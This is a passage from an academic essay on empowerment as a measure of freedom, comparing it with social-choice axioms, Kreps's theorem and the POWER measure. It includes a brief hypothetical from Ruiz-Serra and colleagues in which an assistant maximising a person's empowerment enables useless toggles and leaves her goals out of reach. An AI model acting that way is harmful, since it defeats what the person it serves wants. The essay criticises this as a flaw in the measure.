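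So any action outside the hull could help with some goal, but it raises empowerment only if it also lies outside the larger ball.

### More possible outcomes, less empowerment

Weak monotonicity fails for reachable sets. The menus below differ in how much say the agent has over which state results.

| Menu | Reachable set | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| two actions: one always leads to 1, the other to 2 | {1, 2} | 1 bit |
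| one action: a random draw from all four states | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 0 bits |
| two actions: one leads to 1 or 3, the other to 2 or 4, each by a coin toss | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 bit |
| four actions: each always leads to a different state | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2 bits |

The second menu can produce every state that the first can, plus two more, yet its empowerment is zero. Extra copies of the random action wouldn't increase it. The number of reachable states only sets an upper limit on empowerment, which may be far lower. Suppose an agent has a hundred actions, each of which has a 1% chance of producing its own new state and otherwise leaves things as they are. The agent can reach 101 states, but its empowerment is 0.066 bits.

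In *Opportunity sets and uncertain consequences*, Bossert (2000) studies menus in which each item has a set of possible consequences. One of the rankings he characterises depends on the total number of possible consequences across the menu. It would rank the random draw, which has four possible consequences, above the two reliable actions, which have two in total. Empowerment ranks the two reliable actions higher.

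Randomness in an action's results doesn't reduce empowerment if no other action can produce the same results. In the third menu, the agent can't control whether it gets 1 or 3, or whether it gets 2 or 4, but it can always choose between an odd and an even number. Its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if each action had only one possible result. Jung and colleagues note that empowerment is highest when different actions can lead only to non-overlapping sets of states.

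An axiom about freedom of choice should apply to the menu, and empowerment satisfies weak monotonicity there. Monotonicity fails for reachable sets, but this isn't a defect, because the agent doesn't choose from a reachable set, so it isn't an opportunity set. In the second menu nature makes the choice, and this is the case in which Foster gives up monotonicity.

Psychological research gives some support to ranking the random draw low. Salge and colleagues connect empowerment with Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, according to which people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random results or none. They also cite experiments in which people associated low empowerment in a control task with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. These findings suggest that people care about control, but don't show that it is all they care about.

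The random draw gives a person who needs state 3 a 25% chance of getting it, while the two reliable actions give no chance. Neither menu can reproduce the other, so by Nasser's theorem each is better for some goals. Empowerment still ranks the reliable menu higher, which is reasonable for a measure of control. Someone who wants to know whether a state, such as a disaster, is possible at all would need to look at the reachable set and its probabilities instead.

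### Trading reliability for breadth

Most real choices between menus are less extreme. One may offer more outcomes and another more reliable ones. Suppose an agent has four actions, each aimed at a different state. Each misses with probability e, and when it misses, the other three states are equally likely. Someone who knows which action the agent took is then still uncertain by h(e) + e log₂ 3 bits, where h(e) is the entropy of whether it missed and e log₂ 3 is the uncertainty about where it went instead. With equal weights all four states are equally likely, which makes the entropy of the sensor state 2 bits, the most it can be. The empowerment is therefore

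C = 2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3.

| Chance of a miss | Empowerment (bits) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1% | 1.90 | 3.74 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 3.10 |
| 10% | 1.37 | 2.59 |
| 19% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 0.21 | 1.15 |
| 75% | 0 | 1 |

The four unreliable options give more empowerment than two perfectly reliable ones until e reaches about 0.19. Empowerment falls fastest when misses are rare, because h(e) rises steeply near zero. A miss rate of 5% already removes almost one of the four effective options.

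The more options an agent has, the more often its actions can miss before its empowerment falls to that of an agent with two reliable options. If misses again spread evenly over the other outcomes, this miss rate is about 10% for three options, 37% for eight, and 72% for a hundred, where each action works only 28% of the time.

Whether this is a fair exchange depends on what the agent wants to do. Suppose it learns that it needs one of the four states, each equally likely, and has a single attempt. With the four unreliable actions, it succeeds with probability 1 − e. With the two reliable actions, it succeeds half the time, because it can reach only two of the states. By this standard, the four actions are better until e reaches 0.5. At a miss rate of 25%, they succeed 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the reliable pair, but they give less empowerment. If the agent only ever needs one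 of the two states that the reliable actions reach, the reliable pair is never worse. Empowerment's break-even of 0.19 lies between these cases. It is stricter than the single-attempt standard because empowerment measures how well the sensor state identifies the action, and the sensor state alone doesn't show whether the action missed.

The miss rate alone doesn't determine empowerment. Suppose the four states form two pairs, and an action that misses always produces the other state in its pair. The uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action is then only h(e), so C = 2 − h(e). This is never less than 1 bit, because the agent can always choose the pair. Four options with misses of this kind therefore give at least as much empowerment as two reliable ones at every miss rate. At a miss rate of 100%, they give as much as four reliable options, because the agent can get the state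 it wants by aiming for the other state in its pair.

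## Does the comparison hold when both sets gain the same option?

Suppose menu A gives an agent more empowerment than menu B, and both menus then gain the same new action. Independence requires that A still give more empowerment than B. Empowerment satisfies this axiom when every action has its own certain outcome, but not when some actions duplicate others. With noise, the possible outcomes of different actions can also partially overlap, which leads to failures that duplication doesn't explain.

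Foster splits independence into two halves. The first is that adding the same option to two sets preserves their ranking, which he considers fundamental to the notion of freedom. The second is that removing a shared option also preserves the ranking. He finds this half too restrictive because a shared option may be so good that the differences between the other options no longer matter. Geist and Endriss use a weak independence that requires less than Foster's first half, since it only rules out a strict reversal of the ranking when the same option is added to both sets.

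If outcomes are certain, empowerment satisfies weak independence even when several actions lead to the same outcome. When one menu has higher empowerment than another, its actions lead to at least one more distinct outcome. Adding the same action to both menus adds at most one outcome to each, so it can make their empowerment equal but cannot reverse the ranking.

### Options that share no outcomes

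In this example, a panel has four lamps, numbered 1 to 4, and each button press lights exactly one. Buttons d1, d2 and d3 always light lamps 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The other three buttons each light one of two lamps with equal probability: U12 lights lamp 1 or 2, U34 lights lamp 3 or 4, and U24 lights lamp 2 or 4.

Independence holds on this panel if the new button lights only lamps that neither menu could light before. The reason is a rule that Shannon gives in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for symbols that fall into groups which noise never confuses with each other. For two groups with capacities C₁ and C₂, the capacity of the whole set satisfies

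2^C = 2^C₁ + 2^C₂.

In other words, the effective numbers of options add. To see why, let w be the total weight on the first group. The lamp always reveals which group the agent used, which contributes h(w) bits, the entropy of a coin with bias w. The choice within the group contributes at most wC₁ + (1 − w)C₂ bits on average. Their sum is largest when w = 2^C₁/(2^C₁ + 2^C₂), where it equals log₂(2^C₁ + 2^C₂).

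For example, d1 and U12 have the same table as waiting and pressing the faulty switch in the first section, with lamp 1 in place of "dark" and lamp 2 in place of "lit". Together they are worth 5/4 effective options. U34 can't light either of these lamps and is worth one option by itself, so the three buttons together are worth 9/4 effective options, or 1.170 bits.

If a new option shares no outcomes with A or with B, it adds exactly one effective option to each, so their ranking doesn't change, and a tie remains a tie. Both halves of independence therefore hold, even if the options within A and B overlap with each other. The gain in bits still depends on the menu. The new option adds 1 bit to a menu with one effective option, but only 0.322 bits to a menu with four.

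### A reversal that makes sense

Adding the same option to two menus can reverse their ranking when the new option overlaps with the old ones. For example, adding U12 to both {d1, d2} and {d3, U34} reverses their ranking.

| Menu | Effective options before | Effective options after adding U12 |
|---|---|---|
| d1, d2 | 2 | 2 |
| d3, U34 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The new button adds nothing to the first menu, because its owner could already toss a coin and press d1 or d2. It adds one full option to the second menu, because none of that menu's buttons could light lamp 1 or lamp 2. So the second menu overtakes the first, and empowerment violates even weak independence.

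This doesn't seem like a fault. A red car is less useful to someone who already owns one than to someone who owns only a bicycle, and a measure of freedom should be able to reflect that. A measure can't fully account for such duplication if adding the same option to both sets must never reverse their ranking.

Foster's requirement is easier to meet for rankings that leave some pairs of sets unranked. One of Foster's rankings, "effective freedom", starts from a list of preferences the agent may turn out to have. It ranks A at least as high as B only if A's best option is at least as good as B's under every preference on the list. Adding the same option to both sets preserves this ranking, because A's best option still matches or beats B's under each preference. But the ranking doesn't compare {d1, d2} with {d3, U34} if the agent might want either lamp 1 or lamp 3.

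Adding the same option to two menus also cannot reverse their empowerment ranking if randomising over the actions in one menu, A, can reproduce the outcome distribution of every action in the other, B. Randomising over A's actions can still do this after both menus gain the option, so A's empowerment is at least as high as B's before and after, though a tie may become a strict ranking. The reversal above was possible because neither menu could reproduce all of the other's outcome distributions.

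### Kreps's axiom

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) gives a condition weaker than independence that allows for duplication. The paper studies a person who chooses a set now and an object from that set later. If the person's taste is fixed and known, the union of two sets is only as good as the better of the two. Kreps allows the union to be strictly better than both.

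Foster illustrates why this can be reasonable with Jill, a graduate who may prefer either teaching or civil engineering when she has to choose. Having both careers open to her is then better than having either one alone. Barberà and colleagues add a second reason: one of the options may no longer be available by the time she chooses.

For a complete and transitive ranking of the non-empty subsets of a finite set, Kreps uses two axioms.

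1. Monotonicity: a set is at least as good as each of its subsets.
2. If adding B to A gains nothing, then adding B to A together with C gains nothing either, for any C.

Under the second axiom, if A ∪ B ties with A, then A ∪ B ∪ C ties with A ∪ C. An option that adds no value to a small menu must therefore still add none when the menu grows. The axiom does not limit how much an option's value may fall as the menu grows.

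Kreps's theorem is that a ranking satisfies both axioms if and only if there is a finite list of possible future tastes t, with utilities u_t, such that the sets rank in the order of

V(A) = Σ_t max over a in A of u_t(a).

Under each taste, the agent picks the best option in the set A, and the value of the set, V(A), is the sum of these best values. If the utilities include the probabilities of the tastes, V(A) is an average.

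One direction of the proof is short. An extra option never lowers the best value under any taste, so if adding B to A leaves the sum unchanged, the best option in A ∪ B is exactly as good as the best in A under every taste. Adding C to both sets therefore can't create a difference between them.

To prove the other direction, we have to construct the tastes. We take any set A and add every option that would not improve it on its own. By the second axiom, adding these options together doesn't improve A either, so the enlarged set ties with A. We call the enlarged set "closed" because any further option would strictly improve it. For each closed set K, we create one taste that gives utility zero to options in K and a positive number v_K to options outside it. The sum V(A) then leaves out v_K exactly when K contains A. We choose these numbers to produce the right order, starting with the best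 closed sets and working down. All the closed sets that strictly contain K rank above K, so their numbers are already fixed when we get to K, and we can choose v_K large enough to put K at its correct rank.

As this construction shows, the tastes in the theorem needn't be psychologically realistic, and very different lists of tastes can give the same ranking. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, enrich the sets that the person can choose and obtain an essentially unique list, in which each future taste is an expected-utility preference.

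### Two measures that fit the theorem

Deterministic empowerment has a representation of the kind Kreps describes. There is one taste for each outcome, and it assigns a utility of 1 to every action that leads to that outcome and 0 to all others. The highest utility a menu offers under a taste is 1 if the agent can reach that outcome and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all tastes is k, the number of reachable outcomes. Empowerment is log₂ k, which ranks menus in the same order as k. This representation exists even with duplicate actions, although independence fails there.

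The other measure is POWER, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They follow the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state. The optimal value V\*_R(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

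An obvious measure of power is the average of V\*_R(s) over some distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues find two problems with it. It includes the reward for the state where the agent starts, which the agent can't influence, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They correct for both:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of (V\*_R(s) − R(s)).

They also prove that POWER changes continuously as γ falls to zero. In that limit only the next state matters, and the formula becomes

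POWER = average over R of [max over a of Σ P_a(s′) R(s′)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This has Kreps's form, with a reward function in the role of each taste. The tastes are expected-utility preferences, as in the work of Dekel and colleagues, because the agent values an action by its expected reward.

POWER and empowerment rank simple menus the same way. If outcomes are certain and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average best reward from k reachable states is k/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two. POWER therefore ranks these menus by the number of reachable states. Other reward distributions can change this ranking. If only one state ever carries a reward, a menu that leads straight to it has the maximum POWER, however few options it contains.

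### A button that becomes useful later

With noise, empowerment no longer meets the conditions of Kreps's theorem. The example starts with U12 and U34, then adds U24, d1 or both. The last column of the table gives POWER when the reward for lighting each lamp is independently 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Buttons | Empowerment (bits) | Effective options | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| U12, U34 | 1 | 2 | 22/32 |
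| U12, U34, U24 | 1 | 2 | 23/32 |
| U12, U34, d1 | 1.170 | 2.25 | 25/32 |
| U12, U34, U24, d1 | 1.272 | 2.414 | 26/32 |

U12 and U34 light different lamps, so together they give 1 bit of empowerment, and the centre of the smallest ball assigns each lamp a probability of 1/4. U24 is exactly 1 bit from this centre, which puts it on the surface of the ball, so by the test in the previous section it adds no empowerment. This holds even though the agent can't imitate U24 by mixing U12 and U34. Any such mixture lights lamps 1 and 2 equally often, whereas U24 lights lamp 2 half the time and never lights lamp 1.

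Shannon's paper contains a similar case, a noisy channel with four symbols, each with two equally likely results. Its capacity is 1 bit, which the sender can achieve by using only the first and third symbols.

Shannon's rule for groups gives the value of the first three buttons together with d1. The calculation starts without U12. U24 and U34 share lamp 4, and with equal weights they light it half the time and lamps 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. The entropy of the lamp is then 1.5 bits, of which 1 bit remains once the button is known, so the pair has a capacity of 0.5 bits, equivalent to √2 effective options. Button d1 shares no lamp with them and adds one more option, which gives log₂(1 + √2), or 1.272 bits. Putting U12 back doesn't change this, because U12 is 1.022 bits from the centre of the new ball, which is less than the radius of 1.272 bits.

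Adding U24 to {U12, U34} leaves noisy empowerment unchanged, but adding U24 to {U12, U34, d1} raises empowerment by 0.102 bits. This violates Kreps's second axiom, with {U12, U34} as A, {U24} as B and {d1} as C. Noisy empowerment therefore has no Kreps representation, whatever tastes we assume. Foster's half of independence fails too, because {U12, U34} and {U12, U34, U24} are tied, but adding d1 to both makes the second strictly better.

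Empowerment also lacks diminishing returns. A measure has diminishing returns, or is "submodular", if an option never adds more to a larger menu than to a smaller one inside it. Every sum of the kind Kreps describes has this property, since under each taste a new option adds the amount by which it beats the current best, and that amount can't grow when the current best improves. Changing the scale of a measure, for instance from bits to effective options, can sometimes create or destroy diminishing returns. But the failure here survives any change of scale that keeps menus in the same order, because an option that adds nothing to the smaller menu adds something to the larger one. *Ordinal notions of submodularity* (2008) treats Kreps's conditions as versions of submodularity that depend only on the order of the sets.

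POWER avoids the problem because U24 already raises it before d1 is added. If lamps 2 and 4 have reward 1 and the others have reward 0, U24 earns 1 for certain, while U12 and U34 each earn 1/2 on average. This is one of the sixteen equally likely reward functions, so U24 raises POWER by 1/32. The increase is the same after d1 is added, because d1 doesn't help under that reward function.

### Why overlap changes an option's value

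The centre of the ball can be read as a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows the menu but not which button the agent will press, and announces probabilities q for the four lamps. When the agent presses a, the forecaster's expected penalty is D(P_a ‖ q) bits. The centre of the ball is the forecast that makes the largest of these penalties as small as possible. Its largest penalty, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) calls the minimax redundancy, is the capacity.

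With U12 and U34 on the panel, the best forecast gives each lamp probability 1/4. U24 has a KL divergence of 1 bit from this forecast, the same as the other two buttons, so adding it leaves the best forecast unchanged. Button d1 has a divergence of 2 bits, so adding d1 instead changes the best forecast to (4/9, 1/9, 2/9, 2/9), and the highest divergence is then 1.170 bits.

Lamp 2 loses more than half its probability here, while lamps 3 and 4 each lose only a ninth of theirs. The forecaster can give lamp 2 so little probability because U12 also lights lamp 1, which is now much more probable. U24 never lights lamp 1, so its divergence from the forecast rises to 1.670 bits. This is well above 1.170, so the agent now gains from having U24.

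If the new option shares no outcomes with the old ones, the forecaster lowers the probability of every old outcome by the same proportion. Every action that leads only to old outcomes then diverges from the forecast by the same number of extra bits, so an action inside the old ball stays inside the new one. An option that added no empowerment before can start to add some only when overlap makes the forecaster lower the probabilities of some old outcomes by a larger proportion than others.

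Adding d1 makes U24 more useful because the agent can then use d1 in place of U12. Without d1, the agent needs U12 so that lamps 1 and 2 signal something other than U34. Using U24 as well would make lamp 2 ambiguous, since either U12 or U24 could have lit it. With d1 available to light lamp 1, the agent can stop using U12, and lamp 2 then clearly indicates U24.

Kreps's sum cannot represent this kind of complementarity between options, but a minimum can. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any utility for a monotonic ranking of menus can be written in min-max form. The agent chooses the best option under its future taste, but evaluates the menu as if it will have the taste under which the best option is worth least. They describe this as an extreme form of pessimism. The formula for capacity, min over q of max over a of D(P_a ‖ q),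 already has this form, with each forecast q acting as a taste for actions whose outcomes it predicts badly. Every taste counts in Kreps's sum, but the minimum depends only on the least favourable one, and adding d1 changes which one that is.

We learn little about empowerment from its min-max form, because every monotonic measure has one. The form also doesn't make the pessimism reasonable for an agent that will act only once. Such an agent will press one button to light a lamp it wants, and adding d1 doesn't make U24 any better at lighting lamps 2 and 4. The increase in U24's value makes more sense for an agent that uses the panel repeatedly to send messages, because it gains a third button that the receiver will often recognise.

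### A strict reversal

In the example with U24 and d1, a tie became a strict ranking, which weak independence allows. With a little extra noise, the ranking reverses instead. Suppose the first menu contains U12 and U34, unchanged. The second contains U12, U34 and U24, but each malfunctions 2% of the time, lighting one of the four lamps at random. Both menus then gain a reliable d1.

| Menu | Empowerment before (bits) | Empowerment after d1 joins (bits) |
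|---|---|---|
| two clean buttons | 1 | 1.170 |
| three buttons with 2% noise | 0.919 | at least 1.222 |

In the second row, each of the three noisy buttons is 0.919 bits from the even forecast, so their capacity is at most 0.919 bits. Pressing noisy U12 and U34 equally often achieves it. After d1 is added, the agent can press d1 about 41.4% of the time and noisy U34 and U24 about 29.3% each. This gives 1.222 bits, so the new capacity is at least that high.

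The reversal also occurs at noise levels other than 2%. With any positive amount of noise, the three noisy buttons start out behind, and adding d1 to both sets puts them ahead even when the noise is as high as 4%.

With the earlier coin-toss rewards, POWER ranks the three noisy buttons above the two clean ones both before d1 is added (0.714 against 0.688) and after (0.810 against 0.781). But it reverses its ranking of the earlier menus {d1, d2} and {d3, U34}. The first leads by 24/32 to 20/32, but once both gain U12, the second leads by 25/32 to 24/32. A Kreps representation therefore doesn't guarantee weak independence. It allows reversals caused by the new option adding less to one menu than to the other, but not those that require an old option to become more valuable when the new one is added.

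## Does empowerment take account of how good the options are?

The table that determines empowerment doesn't include what any outcome is worth. Swapping any two columns, even those for the best and worst outcomes, changes neither H(S) nor the entropy of any row, so empowerment stays the same. POWER, from the previous section, at least averages over goals an agent might have.

A woman is stuck in a lift with four reliable buttons. One opens the doors, one calls an engineer, one turns the ceiling light green, and one releases the brakes, so that the lift falls. She can also do nothing. She would rather open the doors than call an engineer, and prefers either to doing nothing. She doesn't care about the colour of the light, and falling is by far the worst outcome for her.

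| Outcomes she can bring about | Empowerment (bits) | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| doors open | 0 | doors open |
| lift falls | 0 | lift falls |
| doors open, engineer called, no change | 1.585 | doors open |
| green light, engineer called, no change | 1.585 | engineer called |
| doors open, engineer called, no change, lift falls | 2 | doors open |

The first two rows violate the extension rule, under which {x} ranks above {y} exactly when she prefers x to y. All single-action menus have zero empowerment, so empowerment satisfies the rule only for someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, describe extension as typical of rules that consider the best option, whereas the quantity approach treats all single-option sets as equally good.

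In the fourth row, a worthless green light replaces the open doors, and the score is the same. In the last row, a button that she would never press on purpose raises the score from 1.585 to 2 bits. If the fall killed her, she would have no empowerment afterwards, so an agent that seeks empowered states would have a reason not to press the button. But having the button still raises her empowerment while she is in the lift.

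### Ranking a set by its best option

Economists usually value a set by its best option, which gives the indirect-utility ranking in the last column of the table. This ranking places the open doors above the fall. The set's value changes when the green light replaces the doors, but does not depend on the brake button. It also does not depend on the number of options, so a woman who can only open the doors gets the same value as one with the whole panel.

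Foster characterises this ranking with four axioms.

1. Extension: {x} is at least as good as {y} exactly when the person likes x at least as much as y.
2. Monotonicity, in its simplest case: {x, y} is at least as good as {x}.
3. Half of independence: adding the same new option to two sets preserves their ranking.
4. Composition: if {x} is at least as good as B and at least as good as {y}, it is also at least as good as B with y added.

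Among transitive relations that rank every set at least as high as itself, only the indirect-utility ranking satisfies all four axioms. Let a be the best option in a set A. By extension, {a} ranks at least as high as any other single-option set drawn from A, so by composition it ranks at least as high as A. The second and third axioms together imply that A ranks at least as high as {a}. A therefore ties with {a}, so by extension any two sets rank in the same order as their best options.

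If outcomes are certain and menus are sets of outcomes, empowerment satisfies the second and third axioms but violates extension and composition. Composition fails because the green light, the fall and the open doors each give 0 bits alone, while the green light and the fall together give 1 bit. These values would be the same even if the woman were indifferent between all the outcomes. Foster notes that the four axioms make all sets tie for such a person. Empowerment and indirect utility therefore disagree about whether the number of options matters, as well as whether their quality does.

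Some rankings combine the number of options with their quality. Foster describes two such rules by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu. One compares the best options and breaks ties by number, while the other compares numbers and breaks ties by the best option. The number-first rule satisfies extension, because single-option sets tie on number and are then ranked by quality. We could modify empowerment in the same way, using the best outcome to break ties. But the modified measure would still rank a panel with only the green light and the brake release above one that only opens the doors. Satisfying extension therefore does little to make a ranking sensitive to quality.

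Potoms and Lauwers propose a rule under which the number of options matters much less. It ranks sets by their best options and, if these are equally good, by how many of them each set has. Adding a second way out of the lift that is just as good as the doors would improve the woman's menu, but adding a green light or a brake release would not.

### A control panel that puts every goal out of reach

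Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which an assistant makes a person worse off by maximising her empowerment. The person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it, and her goal is to enter one particular room. There is also a board of seven toggle switches, which none of her possible goals involves. At each of three steps she can try to enter a room, flip a toggle or wait. The assistant, a robot, can make the toggles work while the room commands do nothing, or the reverse.

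Unlike the 2005 definition, their version of empowerment covers the whole sequence of states rather than only the last one, and it lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Since nothing in this world is random, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of different histories the person can produce. With the toggles working, she has eight distinguishable actions at each step (seven flips and waiting), which gives 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the room commands working, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

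| Working controls | Empowerment, whole history (bits) | Empowerment, final state (bits) | Chance of reaching the room she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| toggles | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| room commands | 3.70 | 2.32 | 1 |

The ranking is the same under the original definition. In three steps she can leave the board in any of the 64 patterns with at most three toggles flipped, which gives 6 bits. The room commands give five final positions, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

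Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that their version of empowerment ranks the useless board higher whenever there are more toggles than goals, and that adding toggles or steps can make the margin arbitrarily large. They think real environments are like this because human goals are few and coarse. For example, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies.

The example depends on the toggles being worthless. If the person wanted to make patterns on the board and had no interest in the rooms, the first set of controls would be the right one. Empowerment ranks the controls the same way in both cases because it doesn't take account of what the person wants.

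As with the cars and the train, a narrower sensor would reverse the ranking. If the sensor registered only the person's location, the toggles would give 0 bits of empowerment and the room commands 2.32 bits. But choosing that sensor requires knowing her goals.

### How much do a person's actions reveal about her goal?

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with "goal revelation", the mutual information between a person's goal and the resulting sequence of states. It measures how much an observer of those states would learn about the goal on average. In their version, goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions. It also can't exceed the entropy of the goal, which is 2 bits for four equally likely rooms. Goal revelation is 2 bits when the room commands work and 0 when only the toggles work, because in the second case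 the person keeps trying to enter a room and nothing happens.

Goal revelation depends on which goals people have, but not on whether they achieve them. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two equally likely goals. Pursuing either one succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the same failure, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that pursuing each goal delivers the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what she wants. This assumes that she keeps using the controls as before, since she could aim for the other goal if she noticed the rewiring. The authors conclude that a measure must refer to the attainment of goals to guarantee anything about it, as capability-based power does.

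They also ran a simulation to see how closely the measures agree in environments not designed to separate them. Each state offered eight actions, and each action had randomly drawn probabilities of leading to each of five outcomes in one step. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to achieve her goal. The simulation covered 50,000 states, 50 in each of 1,000 environments.

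Average empowerment was 0.585 bits and average goal revelation was 0.497 bits. Within an environment, the mean rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.751, so they ordered about seven in eight pairs of states the same way. The same state scored highest on both measures in 57.8% of environments.

This last figure shows more agreement than the paper's comparison to a coin flip suggests, since two random choices among 50 states would coincide only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment.

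The authors caution, however, that their simulation favours agreement. Every outcome is someone's possible goal, so no action has effects that are worthless to everyone, and no interface has crossed wires. They say that adding either worthless effects or crossed wires could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how empowerment treats worthless options, because it contains none. Even so, the correlation fell to 0.581 when the authors compared empowerment with a score that rises with the person's chances of attaining the five goals.

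### In defence of ignoring quality

A defender of empowerment can reply that having freedom is different from getting what one wants. A woman whose only button opens the lift doors is luckier than a woman whose only button makes the lift fall, but she has no more choice. On this view, empowerment is right to give both women 0 bits, as the principle of no choice requires. To assess how well off each woman is, one can use another measure alongside empowerment.

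The defence is also practical, since a measure that doesn't depend on goals can be used without knowing what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite several projects that use empowerment, or a substitute for it, to assist people. In one of them, Myers and colleagues work on assistants that increase a person's influence over the future without inferring her rewards.

Measures that include goals require a list of them, and the list may be wrong. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the chosen list and that they didn't consider goals outside it. They also warn that a robot that maximises people's ability to attain goals could game the choice of list. If the list for the hub contained only the four rooms, a person who wanted to use the toggle board would find it frozen, and the score would not reflect her loss.

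### Options that nobody has reason to value

The opposing view is that an option adds freedom only if someone could have a reason to choose it. Foster cites Amartya Sen's definition of capabilities as people's real freedoms to achieve "beings and doings" that they value and have reason to value. He also adapts Sen's example of two sets, one containing a great, a terrific and a wonderful option, and the other a bad, an awful and a dismal one. Counting options ranks the two sets as equally free, and empowerment is 1.585 bits for each.

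We can rank the set of good options higher without knowing exactly what a person prefers, as long as every preference she might have puts each good option above each bad one, whatever order it puts the good options in. Foster's effective freedom compares the sets' best options under every preference on a list, so it ranks the good set higher too. An option adds nothing to a set's effective freedom if no preference on the list ranks it above all the others in the set.

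Foster turns this into a number by counting the outcomes that a set matches or beats under every listed preference, including outcomes outside the set. Suppose the woman in the lift might prefer to open the doors or, if the lift has stopped between floors, to call the engineer, and her other preferences are as before. If she can only open the doors, her set scores 4, because opening them is at least as good as every outcome except calling the engineer. If she can do both, it scores 5. Adding the green light, doing nothing and the brake release leaves the score at 5.

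If the list contains a single preference, this score ranks sets by indirect utility. If the list contains every possible ordering of the outcomes, the score is the number of options in the set. Counting options therefore assumes that the woman might prefer falling to every other outcome.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how much we know. An assistant that can't tell whether someone cares about rooms or toggles has a good reason to count both. It has much less reason to count the brake release, because it can assume the woman doesn't want to fall without knowing much about her. Empowerment can't use that information unless someone builds it into the sensor, for instance by having the sensor record a fall as "no change". This would remove the bonus for being able to fall, but the measure would still give no reason to avoid falling.

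Knowing more about preferences doesn't settle whether freedom is valuable in itself. A person might accept that nobody would choose the brake release and still think a panel without it leaves her less free, because someone else has made the decision for her.

### Do people value larger sets for their own sake?

In *Freedom Counts* (2023), Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about this question. Participants compared the health insurance plans of two imaginary men who needed the same minor operation. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, rated from 1% to 100% for the quality of their staff and for comfort. For each of 15 comparisons, participants judged which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better all things considered.

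The table shows three of the comparisons. Each cell gives the percentages who favoured the first plan, judged the two plans equal, and favoured the second.

| First plan | Second plan | More freedom | Better plan overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| one hospital rated 80 and 80 | one hospital rated 60 and 60 | 42.2 / 55.0 / 2.7 | 86.9 / 10.6 / 2.5 |
| two good hospitals and one rated 20 and 30 | the same two good hospitals | 55.2 / 29.9 / 14.9 | 24.6 / 47.7 / 27.6 |
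| three mediocre hospitals | one hospital better than all three | 68.5 / 7.5 / 24.0 | 15.9 / 11.6 / 72.5 |

The majority judgements about freedom match empowerment in all three rows. Most participants thought that a man with one hospital was equally free whether it was good or bad, that adding a terrible hospital increased freedom, and that three mediocre hospitals gave more freedom than one excellent hospital. Their judgements about which plan was better were quite different, and only about a quarter thought that the terrible hospital improved a plan. These answers support something like empowerment as a measure of freedom, but not as a measure of how good a person's situation is. Even on freedom, many participants disagreed with the majority, and 42.2% said that the man with the better single hospital was freer.

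The worse the added hospital was, the fewer participants said it increased freedom or improved the plan. When it was only slightly worse than the two already in the plan, 66.9% said it increased freedom and 40.7% said it improved the plan. These figures fell to 63.9% and 35.6% for a hospital rated 60 and 60, and to 55.2% and 24.6% for the terrible one. This is some evidence for Sen's side, although a majority still thought the terrible hospital added freedom.

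Ferreira and colleagues count a participant as valuing freedom intrinsically if she judges one plan both freer and better overall, even though the other plan's best hospital is at least as good. More than 80% of participants did this at least once, but they had 15 comparisons in which to do it, so it may be more informative that they did it in 48% of the cases where it was possible. Ferreira and colleagues report that mistakes and a preference for flexibility don't explain the main results, which were similar in all ten countries. But the choices were hypothetical, and participants were judging other people's plans. They also answered the question about freedom before the one about the overall plan, which may have led them to give freedom more weight.

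Results from laboratory experiments are more mixed. Ferreira and colleagues cite studies in which people paid to keep the right to choose for themselves. They also cite an experiment by Toussaert in which more than a quarter of participants preferred to have a tempting option removed. In another they cite, by Le Lec and Tarroux, people valued a menu less than its best option alone, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. These last two results conflict with even weak monotonicity, which empowerment always satisfies.

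## How does the ranking depend on the horizon and on when choices are made?

Empowerment ranks states separately for each horizon, and the order of two states can reverse from one horizon to another. The ranking also depends on whether the agent must fix its whole plan in advance or can react to what it sees along the way.

### A ranking for each horizon

Suppose an agent in state s can move to any of three neighbouring states. All three lead only to one absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. From state t, it can move to two neighbours, each of which leads to two further states where the agent stays. Every outcome is certain, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can be in when the horizon ends.

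| Horizon | Empowerment of s (bits) | Empowerment of t (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.585 | 1 |
| 2 steps or more | 0 | 2 |

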